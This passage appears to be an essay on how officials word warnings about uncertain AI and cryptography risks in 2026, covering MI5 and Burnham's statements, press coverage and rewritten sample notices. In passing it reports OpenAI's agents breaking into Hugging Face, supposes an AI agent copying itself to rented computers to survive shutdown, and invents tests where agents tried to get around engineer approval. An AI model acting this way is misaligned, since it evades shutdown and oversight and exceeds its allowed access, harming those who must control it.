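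A few critics doubted the motives of everyone involved. Paul Walsh, a specialist in online safety, noted that Cloudflare and the big cloud companies sell services that already support post-quantum encryption, and that Anthropic and OpenAI benefit from looking powerful. These interests are real, but Anthropic and OpenAI have also made a costly commitment to finish moving their own systems to post-quantum encryption in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned. Google's target, set in March, was 2029.

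### What people did

CNN and Soghoian put "panic" in their titles, and many of the complaints use the word, but the behaviour they describe is mostly worry and overtime. Boards demanded to know whether their organisations were safe, and security teams, already tired after an autumn of outages, tried to find out. Kostas Chalkias, co-founder of the blockchain company Mysten Labs, wrote that people lost sleep for two days, drew up contingency plans and wasted money on consultants. He also said markets suffered, but gave no figures.

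None of this is panic in the sociologists' sense of headlong flight. Banks that couldn't rule out a break in RSA were sensible to write contingency plans, and the work was wasted because the information was bad. CNN describes no rush by customers to withdraw their money, though the rumour gave them a better reason to than most AI warnings do. This is only weak evidence against a future run, because the rumour lasted a few days, much of it was in technical language, and many depositors may never have heard it.

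The online reaction was mainly rumour and argument. Musk issued a warning just after midnight on 3 December, then wrote early the next day that there was "no immediate risk". On 4 December Martin Shkreli, a former drug company executive, posted a hoax about a mathematical proof that would have had huge consequences for encryption, and OpenAI's Mark Chen had to deny it.

Soghoian is more worried that organisations may repeat the Y2K repairs without the years of planning and testing, and warns that rushed changes can take down important systems. Rob Joyce, a former NSA official, was also urging calm by then, and called the switch a strategic priority and not a tactical emergency. The agencies' request to accelerate "immediately" fits his view, since an organisation can start this week on work that will take years. But a manager who reads only the headline could easily mistake the request for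 an order to replace everything at once.

### What was still unknown on 6 December

As of 6 December 2026, the public did not know which encryption the discoveries weaken, how much computing power an attack would need, or whether it would need a quantum computer. The companies had not said when they made the discoveries or when they told the government. NIST had not published its new retirement dates.

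It was also unclear whether anyone else had found the same weaknesses. Soghoian asks whether the NSA already knew about them and kept quiet to exploit them. He offers no evidence that it did, and says only people with access to secrets could answer. Anthropic and OpenAI warned that American laboratories "are not the only research labs".

According to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to suspend their cryptography research, and the NSA did not immediately reply to a news agency's question about it. The companies argued in a statement that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. AFP took this to mean that the companies' tests were continuing.

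## How officials can word a warning about an uncertain future

The agencies that warned about encryption on 2 December presumably knew which systems were weak and chose not to name them. But an official who warns that AI may escape human control doesn't know how likely that is or when it might happen, though listeners want to know both.

### McCallum's speech to MI5's guests

Sir Ken McCallum gave MI5's annual threat update on 16 October 2025. Most of the speech, reproduced in Hull and Humber Chamber's *MI5 Security Threat Update 2025* (2025), was about terrorists and hostile states.

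McCallum began the passage on AI by saying that terrorists and hostile states already use it, so his listeners could place it among dangers they knew before he asked them to consider a less familiar one. He then turned to future systems that might escape human control and described that risk as potential. Listeners could learn from that word that the harm hadn't happened yet, but not whether it was likely. Metreweli's phrase "potentially catastrophic", used a year later, also leaves the likelihood unclear.

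Next he said that he wasn't predicting anything out of a film. That probably saved him some ridicule, because most people know of machines escaping their makers only from films. But it didn't tell the audience what he had in mind. He could have added a less dramatic scenario, such as an AI agent that keeps copying itself to rented computers after its owner has tried to shut it down.

His reason for preparing was that a security service shouldn't ignore a possible harm just because it is uncertain. By the cost-loss rule, that is a good argument for a small research effort. If ten analysts cost £1 million a year and their work would avert a loss of £1 billion, a 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss is enough to justify their salaries. But the argument doesn't justify something as expensive as the £2 billion power station programme. That programme would avert a loss of £100 billion, so the minister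 needs some idea of whether the chance is above 2% before she pays for it. McCallum finished by saying that work was under way, which is reassuring only to people who trust MI5 to do it.

He didn't say how likely the threat was, when it might arrive, or what the public could do about it. He may have had no honest estimate to give, and the public can do little about an AI system that evades control. But he could have said that nobody can estimate the likelihood, and whether he was thinking of the next two years or the next twenty. The speech looked prescient when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face nine months later, but without either statement, almost nothing could have proved it wrong.

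His caution also seems to have reduced the attention he got. Neither the Algemeiner's *UK Facing Growing Threat From Russia, Iran, and Terrorists, MI5 Chief Says* (2025), based on a Reuters report, nor CNN's *'A new era'* (Paton Walsh, 2025) mentions AI in its headline. Both reported a 35% rise in the number of people MI5 was investigating over state threats, which is easier to write about than a potential risk with no number attached. Other outlets may have given the AI warning more prominence, and the House of Lords debated it in January.

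### Burnham reads out a letter

Andy Burnham's warning, just over a year later, easily made headlines. He gave it to the Liaison Committee, a group of MPs who chair other Commons committees, on 30 November 2026, four days after the attack on the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). According to the committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), he said he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking and wanted to start "a new conversation about AI".

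He then read out two passages from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), which he had received the day before from the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI). In the first, they wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models, and that it was "highly uncertain" how far this would go, including whether AI could build more capable AI with no human involvement. The second was their conclusion. "We believe, though remain highly uncertain," they wrote, that AI capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

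This wording is honest but hard to use. "Could" already means that the thing may not happen, so "highly uncertain" might either repeat that point or describe how thin the evidence is. An intelligence analyst would state the two separately, as likelihood and confidence. One reader will notice "believe" and put the chance above half, another will notice "highly uncertain" and put it at 10%, and neither can tell from the sentence who is right.

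The rest of the letter was more specific. According to the business publication Inc. Russia (2026), the directors cited Anthropic's figure that Claude models led 26% of its research work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year. The directors thought AI could speed up progress considerably as early as 2027.

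They also explained how AI could cause trouble without taking over the whole process. If it writes more code than people can check, companies will have to hand the checking to other AI systems, and mistakes that those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models. But the directors also said that shortages of computing power and training data, and the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results, might slow progress. They admitted that many of their figures came from the companies' own assessments.

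The two passages Burnham read out included almost none of this. MPs learned that the institute was worried and unsure, but very little about why.

### What happened to "highly uncertain"

Downing Street published its press release ten minutes before it published the letter from the AI Security Institute (2026). The release didn't use the phrase "highly uncertain". Its summary of Burnham's view was fairly careful, saying "it looks like we could be approaching" a moment when AI development involves few or no people. But Downing Street also gave journalists an unqualified quotation, "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". ITPro used that quotation and left out the institute's uncertainty.

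Reporters who did work from the hearing handled the phrase differently. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, a Reuters report, kept it in the text but not in the headline. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) changed it to "though is not certain". The new wording can mean much less uncertainty, because someone who is 95% sure of something is not certain of it but would not be called highly uncertain.

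IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards* (2026) kept the words but applied them to the pace of progress, which is closer to the letter's first passage than to its conclusion. bdnews24's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) presented the conclusion as Burnham's own, with no uncertainty.

After finishing the first quotation, Burnham remarked that self-improving AI seemed to have "come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times wrongly attributed those words to the letter, and so presented a politician's impression as a technical institute's finding.

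Journalists could easily drop the institute's hedge because it sat between two commas and the sentence was complete without it. A number inside the claim is harder to drop. Suppose the directors had written (the figure is invented), "There is about a one in three chance that by 2029 companies will be unable to oversee their own AI systems." An editor couldn't cut the number without visibly changing the claim.

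If they had no figure, they could have made their ignorance the main point of the sentence, as they did elsewhere in the letter when they wrote of current safety techniques that "there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems. The Straits Times kept the doubt when it quoted that sentence. One example doesn't prove much, but officials lose nothing by trying it.

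The term "tipping point" caused trouble because Burnham and Downing Street used it differently. Burnham told the committee "We're at the tipping point", while Downing Street said the world was "approaching" one. The Associated Press headline followed Burnham's wording, and Self (2026), in *Burnham*, followed Downing Street's with "nearing", so both were accurate. Downing Street meant the point when AI can improve itself without human direction, whereas Burnham, in the hearing, meant the point at which AI could become a technology that causes significant harm.

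A minister can't plan around a metaphor that changes meaning within an afternoon. The metaphor also overstates what the institute knew. Saying that the world is approaching a moment suggests it will come, but the directors had called it highly uncertain whether AI could build better AI without people. That is arguably a mild case of threat inflation by the broad definition, which ignores motives. Burnham's motives seem to have been good. He told MPs that he didn't want "to alarm anybody", and LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* quotes him as adding that AI "can be a major force for good".

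### AI's part in the attack, and a second bank account

Burnham was also inconsistent about whether the DWP attack used AI, which investigators can check. In a single answer, he said first that the attack's speed and nature "does indicate" AI tools, and then that "we are confirming that it was an AI-enabled attack". Martin notes that Downing Street did not confirm this that day and wrote only that the evidence "suggested" AI tools. LBC's *Cyber attack on DWP was 'AI-enabled', says Burnham* uses "was" in its headline but "likely" in its opening sentence.

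If the investigation finds that somebody used an ordinary script, the government will have to retract its confirmation, and people may then also doubt its better-supported warnings. Burnham could have said that attackers had probably used AI tools, and given a date by which he expected to know more.

He did better with people who claim benefits. He told them "not to worry", which can sound dismissive, but he also explained that payments were continuing and that people might not be able to make or update a claim online. The department put 600 extra staff on its helplines.

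Everyone else had nothing to act on until 2 December, when the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, advised people to open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against such attacks (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). This is sensible advice. People only have to follow it once, and if one bank's systems go down, a customer with an account elsewhere can still buy food.

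But a second account does not protect anyone against AI that builds more AI, which was the main subject of Burnham's warning two days earlier. Someone who heard both might reasonably wonder how they were connected. The advice also came while people were still arguing about the rumour that AI had broken bank encryption, so a nervous customer could take it as a hint that her own bank was unsafe. Narayan could have reduced that risk by saying that the account was for outages, a week's spending money would be enough, and there was no reason to move savings.

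### How alarmed to sound

In October 2026 Jay Clayton, the US Director of National Intelligence, took a calmer approach than Burnham's by presenting AI as something that amplifies known risks. People already understand fraud and hacking, and existing agencies know whose job it is to deal with them, so a warning in this form is easy to act on. This approach fits the evidence on cyber attacks well, but it suits loss of control much less well, because the worry there is about attacks that no criminal or spy ordered.

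Some people think that officials should sound as alarmed as they are. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’* describes the clearest examples, which come from inside the industry. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger wrote that he and his colleagues at Anthropic "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and Jacob Coxon insisted that such fears were "not a marketing stunt". On this view, an official who privately fears a catastrophe but talks about it as if it were routine will mislead her listeners without saying anything false, because they will conclude from her tone that it can't be very serious.

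Hubinger's post was also more informative than most official statements. He gave a probability (more than 10%), a period (ten years) and a reason (Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence). He didn't explain how he got the probability from that reason, and readers can't check it.

The other school holds that restraint preserves trust. In MI5's *Director General Ken McCallum makes first public address* (2020), McCallum made a version of this argument about terrorists and hostile states. He said too much noise risks "giving oxygen to those who mean us harm", though he thought it healthy for the head of MI5 to offer a balanced view from time to time. An official who has avoided alarming language for years will also be easier to believe when she uses it.

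But restrained wording can become evasive. The Financial Times had reported that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from AISI. A Cabinet Office spokesperson responded to the September warnings by saying that the institute "continues to collaborate closely" with industry partners, including Anthropic. The statement, as LBC carried it, didn't address whether the report was true. Burnham, asked about it in the Commons, agreed that AI posed risks to national security and added that it could also help with them. Less than three months later, after receiving new advice, he was talking about tipping points. Someone who had followed only his public remarks would have had little warning that his view was changing.

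Much of this disagreement is about tone, and an official can often satisfy both schools by describing an alarming risk calmly. "I think there is a one in ten chance of this within a decade" is frightening even when said quietly. Some conflict remains, because people notice tone first. Coxon's blunt post spread around the world, while McCallum's careful paragraph didn't make the Reuters or CNN headlines. An official who needs millions of people to act this week may have to start more bluntly, as long as the evidence supports it.

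### What to put in a warning

These cases suggest seven things that a warning should contain:

1. What officials know. These are facts with dates and sources, such as Anthropic's 26% figure, along with the fact that Anthropic produced it.
2. What they infer. The DWP attack was fast, and that is an observation. That AI carried it out is an inference, and the public should hear the reasoning if it is safe to publish.
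3. How likely the harm is, and how confident they are. These belong in separate sentences. If officials can't estimate the likelihood, they should say so and explain what is missing.
4. The period the likelihood covers. "Likely by 2028" is a forecast that people can check, and "likely" alone isn't.
5. Who should act, and how. This includes telling people when they don't need to do anything, and why the recommended step works.
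6. What would change the assessment, in either direction.
7. When the next update will come, even if there is nothing new to report.

Burnham's warning was strong on action by governments and companies. He set out four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and keeping AI a force for good. He had also spoken to the heads of AI companies, and *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) quotes him as saying that some in the industry thought "intervention is needed". Downing Street said a National Cyber Action Plan would follow on 9 December, and proposed standards from AISI before the next G20 meeting in Miami.

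The warning was weak on likelihood and on what evidence would change the government's mind. The institute's letter contained material that could help fix this. If Claude led 26% of Anthropic's research in August 2026 and still led about 26% a year later, that would suggest that one of the obstacles the directors listed had begun to take effect. If the figure had risen to 80%, the directors would have reason to be more worried. An outside body would need to do the measuring, because Anthropic rates itself.

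Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gave both a likelihood and a date in its ransomware forecast for 2028. But IBTimes UK and techUK reported different likelihoods, which suggests that officials should print the percentage range next to the likelihood term.

### Two notices rewritten

The following notice is invented, as are all the facts in this part of the section. It is meant to frighten people:

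> AI hackers could cut off your benefits TONIGHT. Experts warn that autonomous AI agents are swarming council payment systems and could plunge the country into chaos at any moment. No one is safe. Stay vigilant.

A reader doesn't learn whether anything has happened, and "stay vigilant" isn't something she can do at a particular time. Here is a version with the seven parts:

> Since 1 October, attackers have broken into the computers of 14 councils. Three had to delay payments, for two days at most. The attackers did not take any residents' money. We think they used AI agents in at least nine cases, because the attacks adapted to each council's defences within seconds. It is likely (55–75%) that at least one more council will have to delay payments before 31 March. We have moderate confidence in this estimate because we have good records of the attacks but don't know who is behind them. Councils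 should turn on two-step login for all staff this week. Twelve of the 14 break-ins began with a stolen password, and two-step login would probably have stopped them. Residents don't need to move money or change bank accounts. Residents whose payment is more than a day late should call their council on the number printed on their last letter. We will raise our estimate if attackers get past two-step login, and lower it if six weeks pass without a new break-in. Our next update is on 15 January.

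This version is still worrying, as it should be, and a finance director can use it to ask her board for two-step login by Friday.

The second notice is meant to calm people:

> There is no evidence that AI poses any risk to the nation's electricity supply. Strong safeguards are in place, and we are working closely with our partners. The public can be fully reassured.

"No evidence" could mean that officials looked hard and found nothing, or that nobody looked. A version that shows which might read:

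> No AI system has ever interrupted the electricity supply in this country. Network companies use AI agents to plan the flow of power, and an engineer has to approve every change. In 200 tests this summer, agents tried to get around that approval three times, and the safeguards stopped them each time. We infer that the safeguards offer some protection against today's agents, but three attempts are too few to show how reliable the safeguards are. We don't know how well they would work against more capable agents. There is a remote chance (5% or less) that an AI agent will cause a regional blackout in the next 12 months. We have low confidence in this estimate because we have tested only two of the six agents in use. We can't estimate the chance after that, because nobody has yet tested the systems that companies will be using. Companies must keep an engineer in charge of every change, and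 must show us by 1 June that they can run their networks for a week without AI. Households need only prepare as they would for any power cut, such as by keeping a torch and a charged phone. We will raise our estimate if an agent gets past the safeguards in a test, and lower it if none does in the next 1,000 tests. We will publish the results on 1 June.

The sentence about three attempts matters because a clean record of three is compatible with very poor safeguards. Safeguards that failed 60% of the time would still stop three attempts in a row about 6% of the time. The word "robust" in the soothing notice obscured how weak this evidence was.

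Both rewritten notices are several times longer than the originals, and many people will read only the first two lines. A text message has room for perhaps the action, the likelihood and a link. For the councils, it could read, "More council payments are likely to be late before 31 March. You don't need to move money. Next update 15 January."

### Where the method fails

Officials often can't publish what they know, as the NSA couldn't with the weak encryption. The British government may have strong evidence that AI was used against the DWP, but if it explained how it could tell, the next attackers would know what to disguise. An official can at least say that she is leaving something out, why, and when she expects to publish it. She can also let outside experts see the evidence and report whether they agree with her conclusion. Neither step helps much if people distrust the experts as well,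 or if the missing fact is the one they need in order to act.

The method also assumes that someone can estimate a likelihood. The practitioners in the Institute for Security and Technology's survey disagreed widely about the chance of losing control of AI, and a notice that gave only their median, "about a third", would hide that disagreement. Giving the whole range would be accurate, but readers might not know what to do with it. It would help them more to know what the experts disagree about, such as whether safety methods that work on today's models will work on later ones. Officials also have to choose which experts to include. If they leave out everyone who thinks the danger is imaginary, or everyone at the AI companies, the range will look narrower than it is.

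Some readers want to misuse the notice. A fraudster can ring a pensioner, quote Narayan's advice and offer to open the second account for her. A sentence saying that nobody from the government or a bank will call about this would have helped. Criminals who read the invented notice to councils learn that defenders are relying on two-step login, and they may look for ways around it. They would probably have found that out anyway, but other details could help criminals more than they help the public.

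Political opponents and careless editors are harder to guard against. "There is a remote chance that an AI agent will cause a regional blackout" can become "Government admits AI could black out Britain", and every word of that headline is defensible. The official can't prevent this, but she can state the probability as a percentage in the same sentence as the danger, so that anyone who checks will find it. She can also make sure her colleagues use the same sentence when reporters ask them for a stronger one.

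Regular updates also have a drawback. If the electricity regulator publishes "no change" for five years, fewer people will open each new notice, and those who stop may miss the one that raises the estimate. The regulator could publish a full notice only when the estimate changes and otherwise just update the date on a web page, but then readers have to remember to check the page.
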